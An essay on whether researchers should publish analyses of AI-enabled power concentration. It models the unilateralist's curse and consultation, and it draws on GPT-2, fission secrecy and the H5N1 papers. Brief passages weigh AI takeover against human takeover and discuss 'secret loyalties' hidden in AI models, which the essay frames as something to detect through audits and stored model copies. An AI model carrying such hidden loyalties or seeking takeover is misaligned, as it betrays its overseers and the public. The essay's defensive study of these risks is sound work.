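Two people's errors are independent if one person's mistake gives no clue to the other's. That is unlikely in a field of a few dozen people who read the same forum and often depend on the same funders. Even the frameworks for deciding whether to publish come partly from this group. Open Philanthropy, where Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the April 2025 report, also funded *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), which examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which also issued the 2013 version of the unilateralist's curse paper. Forethought hopes to be that institute's successor.

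Researchers in the field also start from similar premises. Many expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this effect might be weak, in which case no company would gain a lasting lead. Everyone who relied on the premise would then have erred in the same direction, by overestimating the value of a warning.

Avoiding conversation would not make researchers' opinions independent, because two researchers who have never met can make the same mistake by trusting the same book. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of independence between opinions. Which kind applies depends on how people influence one another and what evidence they share.

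Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note that real people are likely to have "non-independent information", and that allowing for it would make the model far more complex. A simple version is still manageable. Suppose each person's error has two parts, a shared part S and a private part E:

d = √0.5 × S + √0.5 × E

S is the same for everyone, while E is drawn separately for each person. Both follow the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights keep the typical total error at 1. Half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then shared. For an analysis with V* = −1, a person holds back if E is below √2 − S. The chance that at least one of N people publishes is

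P = 1 − the average, over all values of S, of F(√2 − S)^N

For thirty people, the chance of release is then about 71%, compared with 99.4% when errors are independent. The table shows how this chance falls as people share more of their error.

| Share of the error variance in common | Five people | Thirty people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 99.4% |
| Half | 41% | 71% |
| Nine tenths | 26% | 36% |
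| All | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If people share all of their error, they all reach the same conclusion, and a group of thirty is no more likely to publish than one person. A close-knit field therefore suffers less from the curse than the basic model suggests. But its members are more likely to all be wrong together, with nobody to notice the mistake. If five people share half their error, they all wrongly withhold a beneficial analysis (V* = +1) about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors are independent.

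Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence when their errors are shared. Suppose an analysis is equally likely to have a value of +1 or −1, and five people all judge it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are about 4,200 to one. If half the error is shared, the odds fall to 39 to one. If all of it is shared, the odds are about five to one, the same as for a single person.

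Shared error also makes a majority vote less reliable. Five people voting on an analysis whose value is −1 would release it 10.6% of the time if they share half their error, compared with 3.1% if their errors are independent. This is still better than the 15.9% for one person deciding alone.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the more general point that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the half-shared case, the average judgment of thirty researchers is about as accurate as that of two independent people, and adding more colleagues would never make it more accurate than that. One equally accurate outsider with errors independent of theirs would add more than any number of additional insiders. The three political scientists who commented on the April 2025 report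 may therefore have contributed disproportionately to the judgment behind it.

### Disagreements about values

In the model, people disagree only because they misjudge V*. Researchers on power concentration may also disagree because they want different things. For example, they differ over whom to fear. 80,000 Hours points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Suppose two researchers agree that publishing an analysis would lead to such oversight. One who mainly fears company executives would count this as a benefit, while one who mainly fears heads of state might count it as a harm, and better predictions would not resolve that disagreement.

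They also differ over how bad a human takeover would be compared with a takeover by AI systems acting on their own. This affects the value of a warning because some safeguards may reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, a single AI project with no competitors would be under less pressure to skimp on safety, but it would give a few people more power.

In a forum post he described as rough notes, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leaned towards the unusual view that an AI takeover would be preferable to a human one. He argued that AI developers reward their systems for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people. He accepted that an AI takeover would suggest that this training had gone badly wrong, but he thought a person willing to seize the world would probably also be much worse than average, and more likely than an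 AI to be vengeful or sadistic.

Many of the replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* dispute its factual claims. One commenter thought the comparison depended on how hard it is to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If it is hard, an AI that took over would probably have goals hostile to human survival. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement. Two other commenters disagreed about how bad extinction is compared with other outcomes, which evidence alone could not settle. One thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, because survivors might one day improve their situation. The other thought that keeping people alive but powerless under a dictator would be ethically not much different from extinction.

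Differences of this kind widen the range of opinion about publication. Suppose the value of an analysis averages −1 across the field but varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the standard deviation of errors in people's estimates. The chance that at least one of five people publishes then rises from 57.8% to about 75%. Some of these publications would not be mistakes by the author's own standards, because the author would still approve of publishing even knowing every consequence. Judging whether the group publishes too much therefore requires choosing whose values count.

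A colleague's silence also becomes harder to interpret. It may mean that she has noticed a danger, or only that her politics differ from the author's. An author who can't tell which should give the silence less weight than it has in the model.

### Who publishes

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. This holds for Thomas Austin's rabbits, which would have bred just as fast if a neighbour had released them. The effect of an article depends much more on its source. A well-known institute can reach officials who would not see an obscure forum post, but people who want power may also take the institute's ideas more seriously.

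The same argument can appear in both forms. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published in the institute's newsletter, is a revised version of Davidson's rough notes. It is written in the first person plural and begins by acknowledging that AI takeover is a serious risk. No public data show whether the two versions differed in their influence on officials or anyone else, so the importance of the source remains an inference.

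If a larger audience multiplies the benefits and harms of publication equally, an institute is no more likely than an unknown author to misjudge whether publishing is worthwhile, but an institute with ten times the reach would do ten times the damage when it is wrong. The curse is therefore more serious if the most optimistic person in the field is prominent than if that person is obscure.

This also changes the reasoning about the decisive case. In the model, once someone has published, nobody else's choice matters. In practice, an institute can still limit an obscure post's influence by declining to repeat it, although a journalist or another prominent author may spread it anyway. The institute therefore can't assume that restraint is pointless just because the idea is already online.

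### How much to publish, and when

Authors can also choose how much to reveal. Shevlane and Dafoe list several levels of disclosure for AI research, from basic insights to detailed results, code and easy-to-use tools. An analysis of power concentration may contain no code, but its author can still choose between a general warning, an account of the safeguards and a detailed study of how those safeguards might fail. Under a graded release, the author publishes the general findings and gives sensitive detail only to selected readers, or to nobody.

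80,000 Hours expects work on safeguards to be harder for power-seekers to misuse than detailed threat modelling, which examines how someone might gain power. But threat modelling may be necessary to find the safeguards, which is why Davidson recommended more of it on the podcast AXRP. It had led him to the idea that AI companies could deposit copies of their models in a secure place, where testers could look for secret loyalties years later with better methods. An author could publish that proposal while saying little about how to create a secret loyalty.

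If a safer version of an analysis keeps most of the benefit, optimists and pessimists may both accept it, which weakens the curse. If they can't agree on a version, the curse affects the level of detail. Anyone can publish more detail, which nobody can then withdraw, so the author who favours the most detail determines how much becomes public. A vague warning can also lead to a detailed one, since Shevlane and Dafoe note that publications without practical tools often prompt further work that makes the research easier to apply.

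Reconsidering a withheld analysis makes release more likely even when there is only one author. Suppose she has an analysis with V* = −1 and reviews it once a year. Half of her error persists from year to year and half is new each time. She has a 54% chance of publishing it within ten years, compared with 15.9% if she decides only once.

The true value of publishing may also change while she waits. Once a safeguard is in place, a description of the weakness it removed may do little harm. But if AI systems become capable of helping with a coup before anyone acts, a warning may arrive too late to be useful. An author who changes her mind without new facts like these should suspect that her new estimate differs only because its error is more favourable to publication.

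### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

All these calculations assume that the analysis is harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework offers a way to approach the question of whether most analyses of power concentration are. They developed it after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. They considered deliberate misuse of AI research and left aside the wider benefits of openness. Applying their framework to studies of coups is an inference.

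They consider whether attackers could have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether attackers can understand and use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Defenders too may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put into practice.

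Publishing a software flaw can favour defenders, because a company that knows about the flaw can often write a correction within weeks and send it to users automatically. At the other extreme, publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI resemble software flaws less than people assume, because these misuses exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

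Constitutions, military command structures and procurement rules are also slow to repair. An AI company can adopt some safeguards on its own, such as audits for hidden loyalties, but others need new laws. A researcher who finds a software flaw can usually warn the company that made the program, which wants to fix it, but the official or executive who could repair a weakness in an institution may be the person most tempted to exploit it.

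Other features of the problem favour publication. Few readers control the AI systems, soldiers or institutions needed to act on a dangerous idea, and those who do often have expert staff and may work out the idea without help. There are many more legislators, civil servants and officers who might resist a coup. Many of them may never have considered the danger, so they have more to learn from a general warning than a determined power-seeker does.

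Public knowledge may also protect people directly, whereas knowledge of a software flaw only helps someone write a fix. Davidson told AXRP that he found the theory of military coups in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. According to Singh, soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each one's behaviour depends on what he expects the others to do. A minority can succeed if everyone else wrongly believes that it has general support. People are less likely to be misled if they know in advance that their colleagues would also oppose a seizure of power.

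This protection depends on people whose cooperation is still needed. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed back power after widespread dissatisfaction. Informing soldiers and officials therefore probably does the most good before governments automate their work.

AI has also advanced a great deal since Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. Current AI models can explain an idea to people who could not have applied it alone, which brings more people into the Goldilocks zone. They may also help capable people discover the idea without the publication, which takes them out of it. Defenders get the same help, so the net effect is unclear.

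The likely value of publishing an analysis therefore depends on its content. General warnings and proposals for safeguards will probably often do more good than harm. For example, defenders can insist on tests for secret loyalties without knowing how to create such loyalties. The value of detailed accounts of how a particular institution could fail is more doubtful, especially if nobody can fix the weakness soon. The curse matters most for these detailed accounts, while wrongly withholding a general warning may be a greater danger than wrongly publishing it.

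Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that publishing is fine because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each author could use the others as an excuse, and all of them might publish something that none would have wanted to release alone.

### How far the model applies

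The central condition of the model still holds, because any of these researchers can publish without permission. The other assumptions fail in different directions.

| Assumption | Fit with this field | Effect of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Poor | Fewer harmful releases, but agreement is weaker evidence |
| Everyone wants the same outcome | Partial | More releases, some of them not mistakes by the author's standards |
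| The value is the same whoever publishes | Poor | Less harm if the optimist is obscure, more if prominent |
| Publication is all or nothing | Poor | Less harm if authors accept a safer version; otherwise too much detail |
| Each person decides once | Poor | More releases over time |

The effects of shared error and differing values can largely cancel out. If thirty people share half of their error but differ in their values by as much as the typical error, the chance that at least one of them publishes an analysis at −1 returns to about 95%. That figure assumes their values vary independently, which may overstate how much people in such a small circle differ. It is therefore easier to defend the direction of the curse than any particular percentage.

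## Consulting colleagues before publishing

A researcher who doesn't know how many others have the same analysis, or why they have kept quiet, can try asking them. In pre-publication consultation, an author asks others for their judgment but still decides whether to publish. Bostrom and colleagues describe sharing data and reasoning as a possible "first line of defense" against the curse. The people an author consults may know something she doesn't. Even if they don't, their errors will differ from hers, so combining their estimates with her own cancels some of the error.

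### What to send and what to ask

Many authors already send drafts to colleagues, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar did with their April 2025 report. But colleagues who are asked for comments usually suggest improvements to the argument, and may never consider whether the work should be published. The procedure below uses a more specific request. It is inferred from the model and is not an established practice in the field.

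The author first sends colleagues a short outline of the subject, the likely readers and the kind of detail involved, without the detail itself. Those who agree to help then receive as much of the draft as they need to judge it. Before any discussion, and without knowing the author's opinion, each writes down how good or bad they think publication would be, perhaps on a scale from −3 to +3. Each also says whether they have ever withheld something similar. They then exchange reasons.

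If a colleague hasn't published the same idea, that is evidence against publishing it only if she had the idea and decided to withhold it. Asking her about withheld work helps the author find out whether she did, and count the people who could publish.

Choosing the readers is harder. Nonlinear's digest on information hazards lists possible responses to a hazard, including showing the material to a few people and asking their opinion on wider sharing. Corey Wood, who did the research for the digest, asks in a note how to decide whom to include. People in the field tend to share errors, so the author should include well-informed outsiders, such as a former official who knows how people in government would read a study of AI-enabled coups.

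If everyone's judgment is equally reliable, the author should give her own estimate the same weight as each colleague's. Suppose she puts the value of publication at 1, and three colleagues put it at 0.2, −0.5 and −1.1. The average is −0.1, so she should hold back. If one colleague turns out to know something important that the others don't, the group should revise its estimates before averaging them.

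### How much averaging helps

Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error, so the chance that the author publishes an analysis with V* = −1 falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. The chance that she wrongly withholds a beneficial analysis (V* = +1) falls by the same amount. Raising the threshold for publication instead would prevent harmful releases, but she would also withhold more good work.

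Consultation weakens the curse but doesn't remove it. If five authors have the same harmful analysis and consult nobody, the chance that at least one publishes is 57.8%. If each consults three different colleagues, the chance falls to 10.9%, but this takes twenty people in total. If the five authors instead found one another and acted on the average of their five estimates, the chance would be 1.3%. Finding the other people who have the analysis therefore helps more than finding extra readers.

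Pooling estimates also does better than a majority vote among the same five people, which would release the analysis 3.1% of the time, because a vote ignores how strongly each person favors or opposes release. But the advantage over each person being cautious without consulting the others may be modest. In Bostrom and colleagues' own five-person example, people who each adopt a suitable threshold without communicating do nearly as well on average as people who share everything they know.

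### How consultation can fail

The table shows how the 2.3% figure changes when an author consults three colleagues less carefully. The rows are illustrations from the model, since no experiment has measured these failures among people who write power-concentration analyses.

| How the author consults | Chance of publishing at V* = −1 |
|---|---|
| Averages four independent estimates | 2.3% |
| Gives her own estimate half of the total weight | 4.2% |
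| States her view first, and each reader moves halfway towards it | 6.5% |
| Consults people who share half of her error variance | 10.3% |
| Consults nobody, or ignores the advice | 15.9% |
| Picks readers who each lean one unit towards publication | 30.9% |

Authors tend to send drafts to people they like and work with, who may also be the people most likely to approve. If three such readers each overvalue publication by the size of one typical error, the author is about twice as likely to release a harmful analysis as if she had asked nobody, and she will feel more confident about it. Even if they overvalue it by only two thirds of a typical error, the benefit of asking them disappears.

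Early opinions can sway later ones. Many people comment on drafts in a shared document, where the second reader sees what the first one wrote. Four people may then appear to agree when three of them have mostly followed the first. Collecting their opinions privately avoids this and takes almost no extra effort.

The hardest problem is that consultation spreads the material. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when people disagree about releasing information, sharing it may itself be the disputed act. Each reader could also publish it. If the three readers felt free to act on their own estimates, four people could release the analysis, and the chance that at least one would do so at V* = −1 would be 49.9%. An author who consults colleagues therefore needs them to agree not to publish or pass on what they receive.

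Beginning with an outline reduces this danger. Nonlinear's digest includes the advice that someone can warn of a danger without giving specifics by describing it more abstractly, and that the argument often still works. But a vague description makes a reader's estimate less accurate. Sometimes the sensitive part is a single idea, such as an unnoticed weakness in an institution, and even the outline would give it away.

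Bostrom and colleagues mention further limits. Communication takes time, and people who could each take the same step may be unable to identify one another. Disagreement often persists even after everyone has heard and discussed the relevant facts.

### The release of GPT-2

In 2019 several groups had to decide separately whether to release the same kind of AI model, and only some of them consulted anyone first. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

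That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version. It withheld the weights of the largest version, the 1.5 billion numbers the model had learned in training, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive text. It planned to release larger versions in stages while watching for misuse.

On 6 June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had worked on it for about 200 hours, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. His post asked for arguments against releasing the model, and he emailed OpenAI at the same time.

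By the next day Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark, head of OpenAI's policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, and mentioned Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy told Shevlane that this changed his beliefs about the harm, but he left the call still inclined to release the model.

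Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris said that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. He cared more about AI researchers becoming comfortable with delaying releases before anyone built something far more dangerous. Leahy agreed immediately. On 13 June, a week after his first announcement, he published his decision to withhold the model.

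*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) traces many disputes about publication to different beliefs about present risks, whether withholding works, and what future systems will require. Clark had argued about present risks, and Shlegeris argued about the future. In the model's terms, Shlegeris gave Leahy a reason to think V* was negative that Leahy had left out of his estimate. Averaging opinions might have led to the opposite decision, because Leahy thought most people who responded to his post supported release. His case is therefore better evidence for exchanging reasons than for averaging opinions.

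Consultation also corrected a factual mistake. With OpenAI's help, Leahy learned that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its score on one standard test of language modelling as 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, where lower is better. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released. Withholding it probably prevented very little harm, but he still did so, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message.

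Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice. On 22 August, they and their colleagues announced their own replication of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) and published the model's weights. They estimated the cost of replication at about $50,000 and argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do it, many others could too. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions but received no answer. According to Shevlane, they did not discuss their release plan with OpenAI's policy team.

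Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a progress report saying that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Its staff had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a model of the largest size. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that these conversations required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and that it was unclear whom to approach in other organisations or how the discussions should work. OpenAI had apparently not spoken to the two students, whose messages had gone unanswered.

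In September a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. The team had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, but had not approached OpenAI's policy team. So an author who chooses her own advisers can consult someone and still miss the people who decided to hold back.

### What people later learned about the harm

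OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 on 5 November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledging that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for a smaller version that was already public. Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success because it delayed malicious users from getting an equivalent model by about four to seven months.

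Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the worry about releasing GPT-2 was "just misguided". He thinks developers should release a model by default if they can be very confident that it won't cause an irreversible catastrophe, but should go very slowly once there is even a small risk of one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that it had still been worth checking, because it became obvious only in retrospect that GPT-2 was harmless. Clark has also become warier of such forecasts. In a 2024 retrospective quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, he stressed how hard it is to predict the timing, scale and severity of harms.

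If Davidson is right, releasing GPT-2 was beneficial, at least in its direct effects, and the students made a better decision than Leahy. The episode would then illustrate how people decide separately, but not the damage the curse can cause, since Leahy's advisers would have persuaded him to withhold something harmless. Shlegeris's argument could still be sound, because it doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, but nobody can observe how AI researchers would have behaved if Leahy had released his model. One consultation also may not settle later decisions. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued in a post explaining why it released a large language model that trying to keep this technology from bad actors was futile.

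### From model weights to written analyses

Like the people who replicated GPT-2, researchers deciding whether to publish a study of AI-enabled coups may not know whom to ask for advice. Organisations in the field could help by naming someone outsiders can consult before publishing. But they should probably avoid announcing which analyses they have withheld. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had given GPT-2 a mystique, which made replicating it more attractive to him.

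Consulting colleagues is in some ways easier for model weights than for written work. People could discuss the dangers of GPT-2 without sharing its weights, but anyone who describes an analysis to a colleague discloses part of it. Computing costs also limited how many people could replicate GPT-2, whereas someone who hears the central idea of an analysis may need only time and expertise to reconstruct the rest.

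The harm is also harder to check. Leahy could compare test scores, and OpenAI could spend nine months looking for signs of misuse. No equivalent test exists for an analysis of power concentration, and a head of state who takes an idea from one has strong reason to hide it. Observing no harm after publication would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it was for GPT-2.

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, offers a closer parallel. Shevlane reports that some researchers considered the paper about it more dangerous than the model, because the paper showed how much AI systems improve with size, which could speed up the whole field. OpenAI staff discussed this concern beforehand and delayed publication for several months, but still published the paper. Shevlane concludes that insights can be harder to control than models, and that researchers have stronger incentives to publish papers. A power-concentration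 analysis consists entirely of insights, so consultation may more often change its timing or level of detail than prevent its publication.

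## Shared review by a committee

Under shared review, a group decides whether and in what form a work is published, and the author accepts the decision. An author who only consults colleagues can still publish against their advice. Nobody has publicly announced such a committee for power-concentration analyses. Experience with shared review comes from nuclear physics, biology and AI safety, so its lessons for this field are inferences.

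In the model, binding review stops the danger from growing with the number of authors. If thirty people have the same harmful analysis and all accept the decision of one panel, the analysis has one chance to be published instead of thirty. This helps only with authors who submit their work.

### How a binding review could work

The author would send the committee a draft, with a note on its likely readers and the passages that worry her. The committee would exclude reviewers with a stake in the result. The remaining reviewers would score the draft privately and then exchange reasons, as in a careful consultation, but they would end with a vote.

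Committee members should be able to vote to clear the draft, ask for cuts, allow a graded release, or hold the work until a set date or until someone has fixed the weakness it describes. Authors should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. The committee should also record its reasons so that others can later check whether it was too strict.

### What the voting rule changes

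Suppose five reviewers judge independently, with the same typical error as in the basic model. The table shows how often they would pass a harmful analysis (V* = −1) and block a beneficial one (V* = +1).

| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful work passes | Beneficial work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

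If a five-member committee can publish an analysis with only one member's approval, it reproduces the unilateralist's curse. Requiring all five approvals lets any one member block an analysis that should be published. A simple majority rule makes it rare for the committee to publish a harmful analysis or block a useful one.

A committee might still want a stricter rule if it thinks releasing a harmful draft is much worse than blocking a useful warning. When harmful and beneficial drafts are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful draft is more than about five times as bad as blocking a beneficial one. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if a harmful release is about 150 times as bad. If just one draft in ten is harmful, these figures rise to about 48 and 1,300.

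Averaging the reviewers' scores would be slightly more accurate than a majority vote, but one reviewer could change the result by exaggerating. If four reviewers score a draft at +1 and the fifth gives it −6, the average is −0.4 and the draft fails, although it would pass a majority vote four to one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so extreme opinions have little influence.

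These figures also depend on who sits on the panel and who chooses it. An author who already favours publication and has a vote on a three-person panel needs only one other member's vote, so her harmful analysis would pass 29.2% of the time. An author may also be able to take a rejected draft to another panel. If she tries up to five independent panels, each deciding by majority, the chance that one passes a harmful analysis is 14.6%. Panels therefore need to share a register of rejected work.

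### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the people who could each take the action themselves, partly because that group is often easy to identify. They also give reasons to widen or narrow the group, but don't settle who should vote.

One problem is that a committee of people able to write a detailed study of AI-enabled coups would lean towards publication. Most of them would have spent months on the subject, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought it better left alone, and anyone who had abandoned it as too dangerous would have no vote.

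Everyone with enough expertise could vote instead, whether or not they could have written the analysis. For a study of coups, the voters might include constitutional lawyers, historians and retired military officers, who are less likely to share AI researchers' errors.

There is also a moral case for including the people a decision affects. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect object. A coup could affect a whole country, but its citizens cannot vote on whether to publish a sensitive text without reading it. At most, the committee could include people who represent them, such as a former judge or members of rival political parties.

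People who refuse to be bound by the result arguably shouldn't have a vote. If four countries agree to accept a majority decision and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, the fifth country's vote would restrict the other four but not the fifth. The same would be true of a researcher who voted on colleagues' drafts but reserved the right to post her own.

The 2016 paper notes that a rule letting the tallest person decide would also remove the group's bias towards action. But the decision would then rest on one person's judgment, and few researchers would accept the rule. A panel of researchers and outside experts seems the best compromise for this field, though nobody has tested one.

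### Nuclear fission, 1939–1946

In 1939, physicists studying uranium tried and failed to agree to withhold their findings from publication, but a committee succeeded a year later. Weart reconstructed both attempts from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had long feared a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms could be split, and he urged physicists at Columbia University in New York to keep such work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the chance of a chain reaction was remote, about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

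On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He said physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. No cable came for weeks. Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay publication. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. But their vote could not bind the physicists in Paris, and when the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per split atom.

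Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Joliot's team with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a team in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with it despite his doubts.

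Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington team's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot still chose to publish. His team disliked secrecy in principle, expected rivals to publish first, and feared losing funds for nuclear power. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany, and they thought only two refugees were behind the plan, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it. The US government's 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that Americans had published in *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

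In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The Columbia team also published its papers.

As in the model, one team had effectively decided for everyone, but it published partly because it expected others to. But some physicists were keeping quiet. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who saw the same danger in 1939 and told nobody until war broke out. A trusted committee might have reassured Joliot that his rivals would wait too.

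In 1940, American physicists began to withhold individual papers. Szilard held back his calculations for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept secret a measurement showing that carbon would work in one. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart therefore thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Individual restraint did not keep all sensitive work out of print. In June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists that described the first step towards making plutonium. They published it because they had failed to see the connection with fission, not because they had judged the risk acceptable. Asking authors to require a higher estimate of a paper's value before publishing would not have stopped the letter, but an informed reviewer could have.

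Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a review that spring under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him doubtful papers, and he usually circulated them among a subcommittee of six before telling the editors the outcome. The subcommittee cleared some papers and withheld others, which went only to a limited number of researchers. *The Smyth Report* describes the system as purely voluntary and very successful. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that within a year 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee, which covered all defence-related research.

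The committee succeeded partly because it gave authors credit for withheld work. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, since they had not yet established their reputations. Breit instead told editors that he expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. They did so in 1946. APS News (2024) quotes a letter in which the editor of *Physical Review* warned the president of the American Physical Society that publishing the papers might attract criticism.

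The committee could also rely on fear of a common enemy and on journals' control over what physicists read. But it did not include Szilard, who had argued longest for secrecy. In the telephone interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit recalled that he left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

### The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

A later American review shows how much a committee's judgment can change. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making altered versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that someone could use it to start a pandemic.

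The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not compel the authors or the journals to comply, but they all waited while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to people who needed them.

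Officials never found a workable way to do this, partly because of export controls. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. The American board met again in late March to consider revised papers and new information about the risks and benefits. Fouchier had clarified, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. This time the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's methods and results. Both papers appeared within three months.

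One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March agenda and speakers to favour publication. If he was right, the people who chose the evidence influenced the result as much as the voting rule did. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could publish, so one country's approval would not have been enough.

The reversal shows that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence, since the board's members had read the same manuscripts and heard the same arguments and could easily have made the same mistake. It doesn't settle which decision was right, because the papers and the available information had changed.

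The review also shows that a committee should not choose a graded release until it knows who will distribute the restricted version and to whom. A committee that wanted to share details of an AI-enabled coup with "trusted officials" would face the same problem, and would also have to decide which officials to trust.

### Recent designs for AI research

Conjecture, an AI company, adopted a binding *Information Hazard Policy* in July 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier decided to withhold his copy of GPT-2. The policy covers discoveries that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, but not studies of coups or political power.

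The policy divides information into secret, private and public. Named individuals may know a secret, while wider groups may share private information. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the chief executive, as coordinator, must normally agree. Releasing information requires more people to agree. Every member of a secret project and the coordinator must agree to make it private. To make private information public, every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

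These rules guard strongly against the unilateralist's curse but create a severe veto problem. The policy gives members no way to appeal when a single colleague overrules them. Employees who deliberately leak information lose their jobs, and the chief executive normally decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides.

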